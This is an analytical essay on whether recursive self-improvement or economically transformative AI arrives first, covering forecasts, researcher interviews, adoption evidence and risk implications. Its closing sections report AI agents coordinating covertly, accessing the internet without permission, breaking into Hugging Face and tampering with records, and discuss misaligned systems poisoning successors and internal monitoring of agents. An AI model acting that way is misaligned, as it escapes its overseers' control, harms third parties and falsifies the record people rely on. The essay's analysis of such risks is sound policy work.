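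Christiano himself now sees "a reasonable chance" that within a year AI will be much better than people at almost everything, as quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Zvi thinks Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016, apart from the timing. But if AI became that capable so soon, there might be little time for output to double slowly first. Christiano's prediction about growth could then hold only if a shortage of factories and robots delayed the fastest growth by several years.

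TAI could also come first without a gradual spread through the economy. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement*, Soares and Bensinger (2022) answer critics who thought Yudkowsky had paid RSI too much attention. Soares argues that an AI may master a world-changing technology before it can improve its own design. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein shapes extremely well but can't do AI research. A far more capable system of that kind might design molecular machines that transform manufacturing or medicine while people still designed all the AI.

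Transformative AI could come before recursive self-improvement, because an AI won't necessarily learn AI research among its first skills. But developers choose what to train their models on, and they have put a lot of effort into programming, which is much closer to AI research than to molecular engineering. Even after an AI designed a new technology, someone would have to build the machines, test them and produce them in quantity, and AI research would continue during that time.

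Others also conclude that transformative AI would come first, because it would be hard for a neural network to rewrite its own weights. An AI able to do that would probably have transformed the world already. But fully automating AI research doesn't require this ability, since an AI can train a successor instead.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues on economic grounds that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. Many people in the industry instead expect AI to change the world mainly by speeding up research. Erdil and Barnett's examples include Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which three of the five main benefits of AI come from research in biology, neuroscience and economics.

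One of their reasons is that research and development has historically contributed only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity, as *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises it. If productivity grows by 2% a year, research accounts for 0.4 percentage points of that. This historical share is weaker evidence about a world with automated research. If AI made research ten times as productive, and its contribution rose in proportion, research would add 4 points a year, which is more than everything else adds now. Diminishing returns would reduce that figure, but we can't infer by how much from the historical share.

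Erdil and Barnett's other reason is that most of a researcher's tasks require not only reasoning but also the ability to act independently, to work with images and other kinds of input, and to stay coherent over long projects. An AI with all of these abilities could also do most other jobs, so there would be no long period in which AI could replace researchers but hardly anyone else.

Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize with Erdil, supports this view with a comparison. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel, he says that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power did increase enormously, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities changed along with it. He and Erdil expect explosive economic growth without an intelligence explosion. (They also have a commercial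 interest in broad automation, which is what Mechanize sells.)

Besiroglu's comparison explains why intelligence alone might not transform an economy, but it doesn't show that the transformation comes before automated research, because the other changes he lists took many decades. Similarly, most of AI's value could come from ordinary jobs even if those jobs were the last to change.

### Drexler's distributed research

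Most of these arguments are about one AI system, or many copies of one, that becomes good enough to take over. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited kind of task, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some of the services would develop AI.

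One AI service could prepare training data, a second could propose architectures, a third could run the training and a fourth could test the result. Each would finish its task and stop. People could add services one by one until AI did nearly all the technical work of developing AI. The improved services would then help produce better ones, so the process would be recursive even though no service redesigned itself or had the goal of doing so.

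In Drexler's account, the "self" in recursive self-improvement is the whole body of AI technology, including the division of labour that produces it. The service that proposes an architecture may have no part in testing it and no successor of its own, whereas in Good's argument one machine designs a better machine, and in *AI 2027* one model trains the next. *Iron Makes Iron* has a category similar to Drexler's, "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input into its own production.

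Drexler put automated research before any general agent that pursues long-term goals of its own. Developers could use AI services to build such an agent, but they wouldn't need one to improve AI or to offer services as wide-ranging as human work. The economy could also change at the same time as AI research, since the same methods would produce services for engineering, medicine and business. AI would do a rising share of research tasks, so RSI would have no clear starting date.

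As Drexler expected, AI companies have automated their research piece by piece, mostly by giving AI limited tasks under human direction. But today's systems are more general than he expected. Companies trained general models and gave the same model many roles, rather than building a separate system for each task, because what a model learned from one kind of work often helped with others. General agents may also be more efficient than a chain of services, since each handover can lose information.

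### Whether research judgement comes late

Zvi reports that many people think AI research still needs humans mainly for their "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and see what an unclear result implies. If taste is the last research skill AI acquires, AI will speed up research for years without taking it over, and it might transform more routine kinds of work in the meantime.

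Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. Experiments would then be much easier to run, but he doesn't think this would make the models "dramatically different in nature". As AI makes good engineering easier to get, a shortage of good ideas becomes the main limit on progress.

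Patel thinks AI can do without much of this taste. Mathematicians mainly want to understand mathematics, so a machine that proves theorems but never invents a new field misses the most valuable part of the work. AI companies mainly want a recipe that works, even if nobody can explain why, so trying out a long list of ideas is more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Ord pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

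He also cites the history of the transformer, which he discussed with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. Researchers published it in 2017, but Douglas argues they could have invented it two years earlier. By then, many people had identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to train models in parallel and to connect distant parts of a text. A persistent AI that knew all this work might have combined it into the transformer sooner.

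That conclusion benefits from hindsight, because in 2015 attention was one of many promising ideas and nobody knew which combination would matter. An AI with poor taste would have had to try many of them. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is a breakthrough. If a $1,000 experiment is enough to test each idea, testing all 1,000 costs $1 million. If each test needs a $1 million training run, the search costs $1 billion, and a researcher who can narrow the list to ten saves $990 million. So how much taste matters depends on how well cheap experiments predict the results of expensive ones.

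Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that the hard part is choosing what to measure. An AI can keep raising its score on a badly chosen measure without becoming more useful. Patel proposes several measures that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These are sensible tests of general ability. But a developer that trains a model on hundreds of video games may get one that is good at learning video games and little else, and a person or an AI has to notice when that happens.

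In an October 2026 Epoch AI article, David Owen and Lynette Bye answered whether AI could automate AI research with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found in AI agents on open-ended research questions also suggest that judgement is arriving later than engineering skill. This doesn't settle whether recursive self-improvement or transformative AI will come first, because doctors, managers and lawyers need judgement too. They often wait years to find out whether they were right, while AI researchers can often find out in days, which gives an AI many more chances to learn judgement in AI research.

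### Whether research requires general ability

Erdil and Barnett's claim about the researcher's job is strongest for the parts of AI development that don't look like programming. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control*, companies need people for such work, including finding new sources of training data, building the systems that turn a small experiment into a full-scale model, and checking that the result is safe. An AI may not be able to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, for example, for some time. The same article cautions that such predictions can be wrong, since designing algorithms seemed one of the jobs safer from automation until AlphaEvolve began to do it.

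A laboratory doesn't have to automate every one of these tasks to get most of the benefit. In a company of 1,000 people, for example, AI might take over the work of 950 while the other 50 negotiate for data, deal with regulators and repair machines. This isn't full automation by a strict definition. Progress could still be nearly as fast if those 50 can keep up with the rest of the process, but it will be much slower if everything has to wait for them.

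The company could also rearrange the work so that AI can do it. It could replace the undigitised papers with synthetic data, or record every experiment in a form its agents can read. Employers in other fields can do this too, but some of their work is physical, such as removing a rusted bolt from a car, and can't be made digital. Automating AI research is therefore likely to require less general ability than its present tasks suggest.

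This weakens Erdil and Barnett's argument but doesn't refute it. An AI that runs a research project for months has to plan, recover from mistakes, and remember why it made earlier decisions. Those abilities would be useful in almost any job, so an AI that replaces whole research teams is unlikely to be as narrow as a chess program, even if it lacks the experience to run a restaurant. Patel's example of the video editor fits this middle position. He expects the first AIs that excel at research to be poor at many other jobs, but to need only about a year to fix that.

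AI research is digital and its results can be checked, which should make it easier for AI to master. Apart from these advantages, there is no obvious reason why AI should reach human level in AI research much sooner or later than in other intellectual work. Accounting and software engineering share many of the same advantages, so there is a clearer case for expecting RSI before AI changes nursing and construction than before it changes office work.

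### How long adoption takes

Even if one AI system became able to do research and most other jobs on the same day, its developers would probably use it for research first, because they would have access before anyone else and would need no new contracts or licences. The claim that research requires general ability can therefore support either order. It implies that other work changes along with research or before it if adoption is fast, but that RSI comes well before AI has transformed the economy if adoption is slow.

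The evidence so far favours slow adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. These effects are small for a technology that was by then writing most of the code at a leading AI company. Patel's interview with Christiano also raised the question of why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR found, progress had doubled.

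Such figures leave out some of AI's value. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experiments that ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots suggest that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. But these gains are still far smaller than a change like the Industrial Revolution.

Adoption could also speed up greatly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. If a person did a task for $200 and AI did it equally well for $1,300, nobody would use the AI. A year later it would cost $100, and a year after that less than $8. Many firms that had ignored AI would then have a reason to adopt it at almost the same time. Epoch also reported in October that the chips under construction could run more AI agents than the United States has workers.

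Lower prices and better models don't remove every delay. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement in models from their effect on society, and suggests that many of the barriers to societal change won't go away just because AI gets more capable. An AI architect might finish a set of plans in a minute and then wait months for planning permission, and making the plans ten times better wouldn't shorten the wait.

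Physical work sets another limit. Suppose half of all working hours go to computer work and half to physical work, and every product needs both in fixed proportions. If AI takes over all the computer work for free and the people who did it move to physical jobs, output doubles. After that, even a vastly more intelligent AI adds nothing until it can also do physical work. In reality, better designs and management would also make physical work more productive, so output could more than double. But a long transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would probably require building robots.

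People who put RSI first can accept all of this. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent systems help to organise factories and design robots, which greatly reduces the obstacles that held back the economy before RSI. People who put TAI first have to believe that firms will adopt AI quickly before it can do all of its own research. They may be right if a shortage of judgement or experiments slows AI research while cheap agents are becoming good at ordinary office work.

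RSI might also matter less to the economy than either side assumes. Noah Smith made this point in his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which argues that the feedback loop is too weak to cause one. Smith expects AI to become superhuman at most things by 2040 whether or not there is an explosion. If he is right, TAI could arrive through ordinary progress, with people still in charge of the research.

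### The two together

Some people think the order hardly matters, because full automation of AI research would itself be a transformation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that this automation would take the world into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Anthropic similarly calls AI that can build itself a major development in the history of technology, with possible benefits throughout science and healthcare.

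One of the two ways to defend this view is causal. If automated researchers can produce an AI that does all white-collar work within months, then RSI and AI that could transform the economy arrive almost together, as in Patel's essay and the AI Futures Project's sequence. This argument depends on research progress carrying over to broad abilities. In the example with the shrinking pass-through, the laboratory automates its research, but AI that could transform the economy still takes a long time to appear.

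The other defence is to count a society as transformed once it no longer needs people to advance its most powerful technology, since that is arguably as large a change as the Industrial Revolution. But a company could fully automate its research in January and use the resulting models only internally until December, while farms, factories and hospitals went on as before.

A common cause is more plausible than either defence on its own. If AI could carry out long projects reliably, it would be much better at both research and many other jobs. A breakthrough in that ability could therefore bring full automation of research and the start of a much wider economic change within a year or two of each other, even if neither caused the other. Laboratories would probably still feel the effects first, since they would have the new model before their customers.

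## Why the order is unknown

People who agree about what AI systems can do and how firms use them could still disagree about whether RSI comes before TAI if they define RSI differently. RSI is already here if AI assistance counts, but not if it requires a laboratory with no human researchers. The table shows which appears to have come first, based on evidence from late 2026.

| | AI that could transform the economy | AI that has transformed the economy |
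|---|---|---|
| Assistance that measurably speeds up AI progress | Assistance probably came first | Assistance came first |
| Full automation of AI research | Open | Open, though slow adoption favours RSI first |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Open | Open |

The evidence settles only the top right cell. METR estimates that AI has helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast. The estimate is uncertain, but even the low end of its range is a speedup. AI hasn't transformed the economy, though. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' output by less than 0.3% a year. Even an effect ten times as large wouldn't double the usual growth rate of about 3%.

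AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than that, but from a small base. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. At that rate, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would reach $500 billion after another 15 points, still less than 0.5% of a world economy of over $100 trillion.

The top left cell is less certain, because today's models might already be able to transform the economy if firms made full use of them. In May 2026, the newsletter fasterplease reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours, but expressed doubt that this would persuade American companies to hand over control. If distrust is the main obstacle, AI that could transform the economy may have arrived at about the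 same time as measurable assistance, or earlier. To test conclusively whether today's models could transform the economy, developers would have to stop improving them for about a decade while everyone else learned to use them.

The other four cells are open because none of their events has clearly happened. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic in ETV Bharat. People may dispute whether self-sustaining acceleration has happened even after it has, since a temporary spurt looks much the same from outside.

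### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, takes over parts of research projects and eventually runs whole projects by itself. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automated research, though they differed greatly on when it would happen and how fast. Only one or two (the paper gives both counts) thought RSI was impossible.

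There was much less agreement about whether progress would become explosive. Sixteen expressed doubts on technical grounds. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

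Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, but they disagreed among themselves. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, for example, while one PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas.

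One former company researcher said this split arose because people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Some sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Committed believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, so some of the difference may have existed before anyone saw a laboratory's internal results.

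The interviewers asked what companies would do with models that could automate research, but not whether automated research would come before an economic transformation. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances. (The paper's abstract gives a higher count, in which 17 of all 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for themselves.) If companies do keep them, they could automate AI research while their customers still had only weaker systems.

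Participants saw reasons for AI companies to use their chips for research, but also reasons to serve customers. In ten interviews, they pointed out that chips used to serve customers can't also do research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. In another ten interviews, which may overlap with the first ten, participants thought the need for money would push companies to sell their best models. A researcher at a leading company saw "vast incentives for them to trade with the rest of the world", because AI companies know so little about other fields.

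The Indian Express reported that by autumn 2026 Anthropic's researchers were working with more capable models than the public could use. That fits the prediction of internal use, but it doesn't show that the gap will last, since developers have always had access to new models before their customers did.

We can't generalize these numbers to all AI researchers, because the sample wasn't random and many participants had published on self-improvement or gone to workshops about it. A single author devised the categories, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

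### Forecasts of different milestones

The AI Futures Project publishes unusually detailed forecasts, which changed a lot during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

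In August the AI Futures Project estimated that date in three ways, using the length of programming tasks AI can do, the leading developer's revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method extrapolates the extra speed that comes from AI, which is the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the extra speed doubles every five months, and set the uplift for an Automated Coder at 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

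The date is sensitive to the current uplift, which nobody knows well. METR found values between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study but thought they were too low. The same calculation gives spring 2029 if the current uplift is 1.2 and spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

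Forecasts changed again five days after METR's November report, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group defines a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

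METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. In August the AI Futures Project had judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of its *AI 2027* scenario, with the effect of AI on research lagging well behind its other measures. Lifland and colleagues now put that effect five months ahead of the scenario, assuming AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. But at the low end of METR's range, where Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times its old level, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.24, and the case for 2027 is much weaker.

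Earlier in the year, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a later date using 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It also points out that changing one parameter in the larger model, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project added its uplift and revenue methods in August partly because people disagreed so strongly about that parameter.

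Forecasts of general AI (AGI) are often later still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

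On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecasts in late July were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general AI, a single system must pass several tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old video game. The first general AI system must also assemble a complicated model car, which isn't part of an AI researcher's job. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures both predate METR's November report.

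The forecasts differ by more than 20 years partly because forecasters really disagree about how fast AI will improve. But an AI could replace a company's researchers while still being worse than a good professional in some other office job, so forecasts of 2027 for one milestone and 2050 for the other don't strictly contradict each other.

None of these forecasts is about TAI. The AI Futures Project's forecast for automating all white-collar work comes closest, but AI research is white-collar work, so by definition AI that can do all white-collar work can't arrive before AI that can do AI research. This doesn't settle whether a collection of weaker systems, none of them able to run a research project, could transform the economy first.

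### Why two dates don't give an order

Even good forecasts for both dates wouldn't be enough to work out which comes first. Suppose a forecaster's mean date is 2029 for RSI and 2031 for TAI, with each date normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 years. The chance that RSI comes first still depends on the correlation between the dates, meaning how much they tend to be early or late together.

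| Correlation between the dates | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that RSI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.2 years | 65% |
| 0 | 4.2 years | 68% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 years | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 years | 93% |

In every row, RSI comes two years before TAI on average. If the dates are independent, RSI can easily be late when TAI is early, which reverses the order. With a correlation of 0.9, whatever delays one usually delays the other by a similar amount, so RSI nearly always comes first. The last column gives the chance that the gap is above zero, treating it as normally distributed with a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of 3 × √(2 × (1 − correlation)) years.

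A high correlation between the dates of recursive self-improvement and transformative AI doesn't make either more likely to come first, though. If both mean dates were 2030, each order would have a 50% chance whatever the correlation. To predict the order, a forecaster needs a reason to expect one earlier, as well as a view of what the two have in common.

AI that can reliably carry out long projects would bring both RSI and TAI forward, and a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would delay both. Other causes would affect them differently. If a company uses scarce chips for automated research instead of serving customers, RSI may come sooner and TAI later. A law against automated research could do the opposite, delaying RSI while firms went on adopting existing models.

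Published forecasts can also rest on different assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster expects RSI in 2028 without a slowdown and in 2035 with one, but expects TAI in 2031 either way, because existing models are enough to produce it. If there is a 50% chance of a slowdown, the two orders are equally likely. But anyone who compared the 2028 date for RSI with the 2031 date for TAI would conclude that RSI comes first.

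### What better measurement could settle

More data would reduce some of this uncertainty. Companies could help estimate the return to research by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how much labour and computing this takes. They have much of this data but keep most of it secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

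Researchers also don't know how well AI's progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to other tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He finds that between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He had little or no data on Anthropic because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's findings about Anthropic.

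Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites more encouraging preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests research taste. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts. But the tasks had verifiable answers, so the results don't show whether the model can choose a worthwhile question when nobody can check the choice.

Poor transfer to uncheckable work would favour RSI first only if AI research depended less on such work than other jobs do, since both include some of it. To find out, evaluators could give each new model open-ended projects in AI research, law, engineering and business, and have specialists judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. If the specialists accepted the models' work in AI research several years before their work in the other fields, that would be good evidence for a long gap.

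The speed of adoption is easier to measure than either of these. Statistical agencies could survey firms on how long they take to start using a new model for work they would otherwise pay people to do, and whether output per worker then rises. They would need to repeat the survey often, since falling prices could make the answers out of date within a year.

Some disagreements are about what the data mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. But it adds that someone can expect rapid gains and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI, and it describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Tests on real work could resolve that disagreement, but more benchmark scores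 won't.

No test could resolve a disagreement that is only about definitions. Suppose two people both expect AI to do 95% of AI research by 2028, the world economy to be growing at 20% a year by 2030, and AI to take over the remaining research in 2032. Both count 20% growth as transformative AI, but one counts 95% as RSI and the other requires 100%. The first will say that RSI comes before transformative AI, and the second will say that it comes after.

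In their interviews, Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as a process of ever faster improvement that eventually needs no human intervention. This definition combines self-sustaining acceleration with full automation, so a participant who expected accelerating progress with a few people still in charge could reasonably have answered either yes or no. One participant objected to the "all or nothing view" that RSI isn't happening today and will one day suddenly work.

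### Observations that would favour each order

We would expect faster progress on benchmarks whichever comes first, so it is weak evidence about the order. If a leading developer let AI choose and run its experiments for a year and its models improved at least as fast as before, while firms in other industries still reported little effect on their output, that would be strong evidence that RSI comes first. A forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested that companies reserving very advanced systems for internal use would be an earlier sign of a fast takeoff.

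TAI would look likely to come first if output per worker rose by, say, 6% a year across many industries instead of 2%, while AI developers still needed people to choose experiments and interpret the results. An early sign would be firms getting large gains from models that were already a year or two old, because that would show that the economy could change a great deal without better models from automated research.

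Revenue gives a rough check in the meantime. ECI scores have been rising by about 15 points a year, and in the past a rise of that size has gone with tenfold growth in the leading developer's revenue. The AI Futures Project already expects that growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold. If scores rise faster while revenue growth slows, each gain in capability is bringing in less revenue than before, which is slight evidence that RSI will come first. But revenue could also lag because companies cut their prices, run short of chips or hold back their best models for safety reasons.

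## How the order changes risk assessment

Governments and AI companies must prepare for advanced AI before they know whether RSI or TAI will come first. The order affects who could see a danger coming and how long they would have to respond. In the table, "RSI first" means AI takes over AI research while the economy still looks much as it does now. "TAI first" means AI transforms the economy while people still direct AI research.

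| | RSI first | TAI first |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Little, since the main signs are inside a few companies | A lot, in jobs, prices and output |
| Who has the most capable systems | Their developers, and perhaps a government or two | Many firms and states, though developers still have newer models |
| Time for institutions to adapt | Perhaps only months | Probably years, but during an economic upheaval |
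| Safety research using strong AI | Mostly inside the companies, while progress is speeding up | Widespread, before the fastest progress |
| Rules triggered by public release | May apply too late | Mostly apply in time |

Having TAI come first looks better on most of these points, but it has its own dangers. Many more people would have powerful AI to misuse, and a society that depended on AI would find it hard to switch off a system that turned out to be unsafe.

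### Warning time and internal use

Warning time is the time between the first sign that outsiders can recognise and the last moment when a response would still work. If AI transformed the economy first, outsiders could hardly miss it, because firms would be buying AI, reorganising their staff and producing more. Full automation of AI research, however, could begin with a company giving its AI agents more to do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder are among those who co-wrote this policy paper, published in September.

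Anthropic's progress in 2026 is a mild example, because anyone who followed only its public models could have missed the acceleration that METR described in November. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outside users do. The figure is loose, but with so much more compute, even a public model can do more inside the company than outsiders would expect.

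Anthropic has also been slow to notice acceleration. In October, its stock market filing warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, the company added that this had already happened, according to Zinner's comparison of the versions.

Such delays matter more as progress speeds up. Suppose a company needs six months of test results to tell a faster trend from one unusually good model, and takes another three months to publish them. Outsiders then learn of the change nine months late. If progress were ten times as fast as before, those nine months would contain seven and a half years of progress at the old pace.

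### Who would have the strongest systems, and for how long

If RSI comes first, a few companies will probably have systems far ahead of everyone else's. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, and if it costs about as much to run as today's AI, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They worry that this would weaken existing checks on power, which work only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than everyone else.

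Very few people could end up in charge of an automated research workforce. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a share structure under which Amodei and his six co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters at Anthropic. A separate trust would elect most of the board, so the founders wouldn't have complete control. But neither arrangement would give the public a say in how the company used such a workforce.

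Competitors could limit such a lead by catching up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is fairly small at today's pace, but if the leader's progress became ten times as fast and the others stayed four months behind, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

Institutions would also have much less time to adapt. Chan and colleagues use work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If the return stayed that high after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. In the growth model, developers would make nearly four years' worth of progress at today's pace in that time, so a law that took 18 months to pass would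 apply to systems very different from the ones legislators had in mind when they started.

Estimates of r are uncertain, given the wide range of figures for past progress, and experiments could delay the research. But even a much smaller speed-up would be a problem where people can't respond any faster. Chan and colleagues contrast cybersecurity, where AI could speed up both attack and defence, with biology. AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

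If TAI came first, institutions would probably have more time. But they would spend part of it dealing with lost jobs and new kinds of crime, and they would have to regulate an industry that much of the economy already depended on.

### Safety research and rules about release

Safety researchers would benefit from a period in which AI is good enough to help them but isn't yet improving at its fastest. Such a period would be likely if transformative AI came before recursive self-improvement. Universities and independent groups could then use strong AI for years, and everyone could learn from accidents involving widely used systems.

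If RSI came first, the systems that automated AI research could also work on safety, but their developers would decide how much safety work they did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12% for work that AI was driving. Anthropic calls these figures conservative, and some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

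If AI made all research ten times as productive and the split between safety and capabilities research stayed the same, safety research would speed up tenfold, but so would the capabilities research it has to keep up with. Some safety research, such as watching how a model behaves over months of real use, also takes time that AI can't shorten.

Developers would also have to trust the AI that did the work. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, and that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice. Monitoring can help. Business Today reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month, and a second system sent about 50 high-priority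 cases a week to human reviewers. With 100 times as many agents and the same rates, people would have to review about 5,000 cases a week.

If TAI came first, rules that apply when a company releases a model would mostly take effect in time, because a model can't do much for the economy until firms can use it. These rules would work badly if RSI came first, because a company could use one model to build the next, and that one to build a third, before releasing any of them. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't properly cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure.

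Companies can fill some of this gap voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. But thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses an objection from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

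### Whether a catastrophe requires RSI

Assessing risk only once RSI begins may be too late, because AI could cause a catastrophe without it. If a model can help a terrorist make a biological weapon, the danger is the same whether people or AI systems designed the model. Soares's argument that AI might master a world-changing technology before it masters AI research also supports starting earlier. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion would *bring forward* biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, which suggests that these dangers would eventually come without one.

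The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows that AI agents can already evade their developer's controls without recursive self-improvement, while people still run the research. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The damage was far from catastrophic.

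The case for concentrating on RSI is mainly about speed. Suppose five years would pass, at the ordinary pace of research, between the first AI that gives terrorists some help with a biological weapon and the first that gives them a great deal. Governments could use those years to improve disease surveillance and build vaccine factories. If research were ten times as fast, they would have six months. On this view, only RSI could take the world from manageable risks to the most extreme ones before anyone had time to react.

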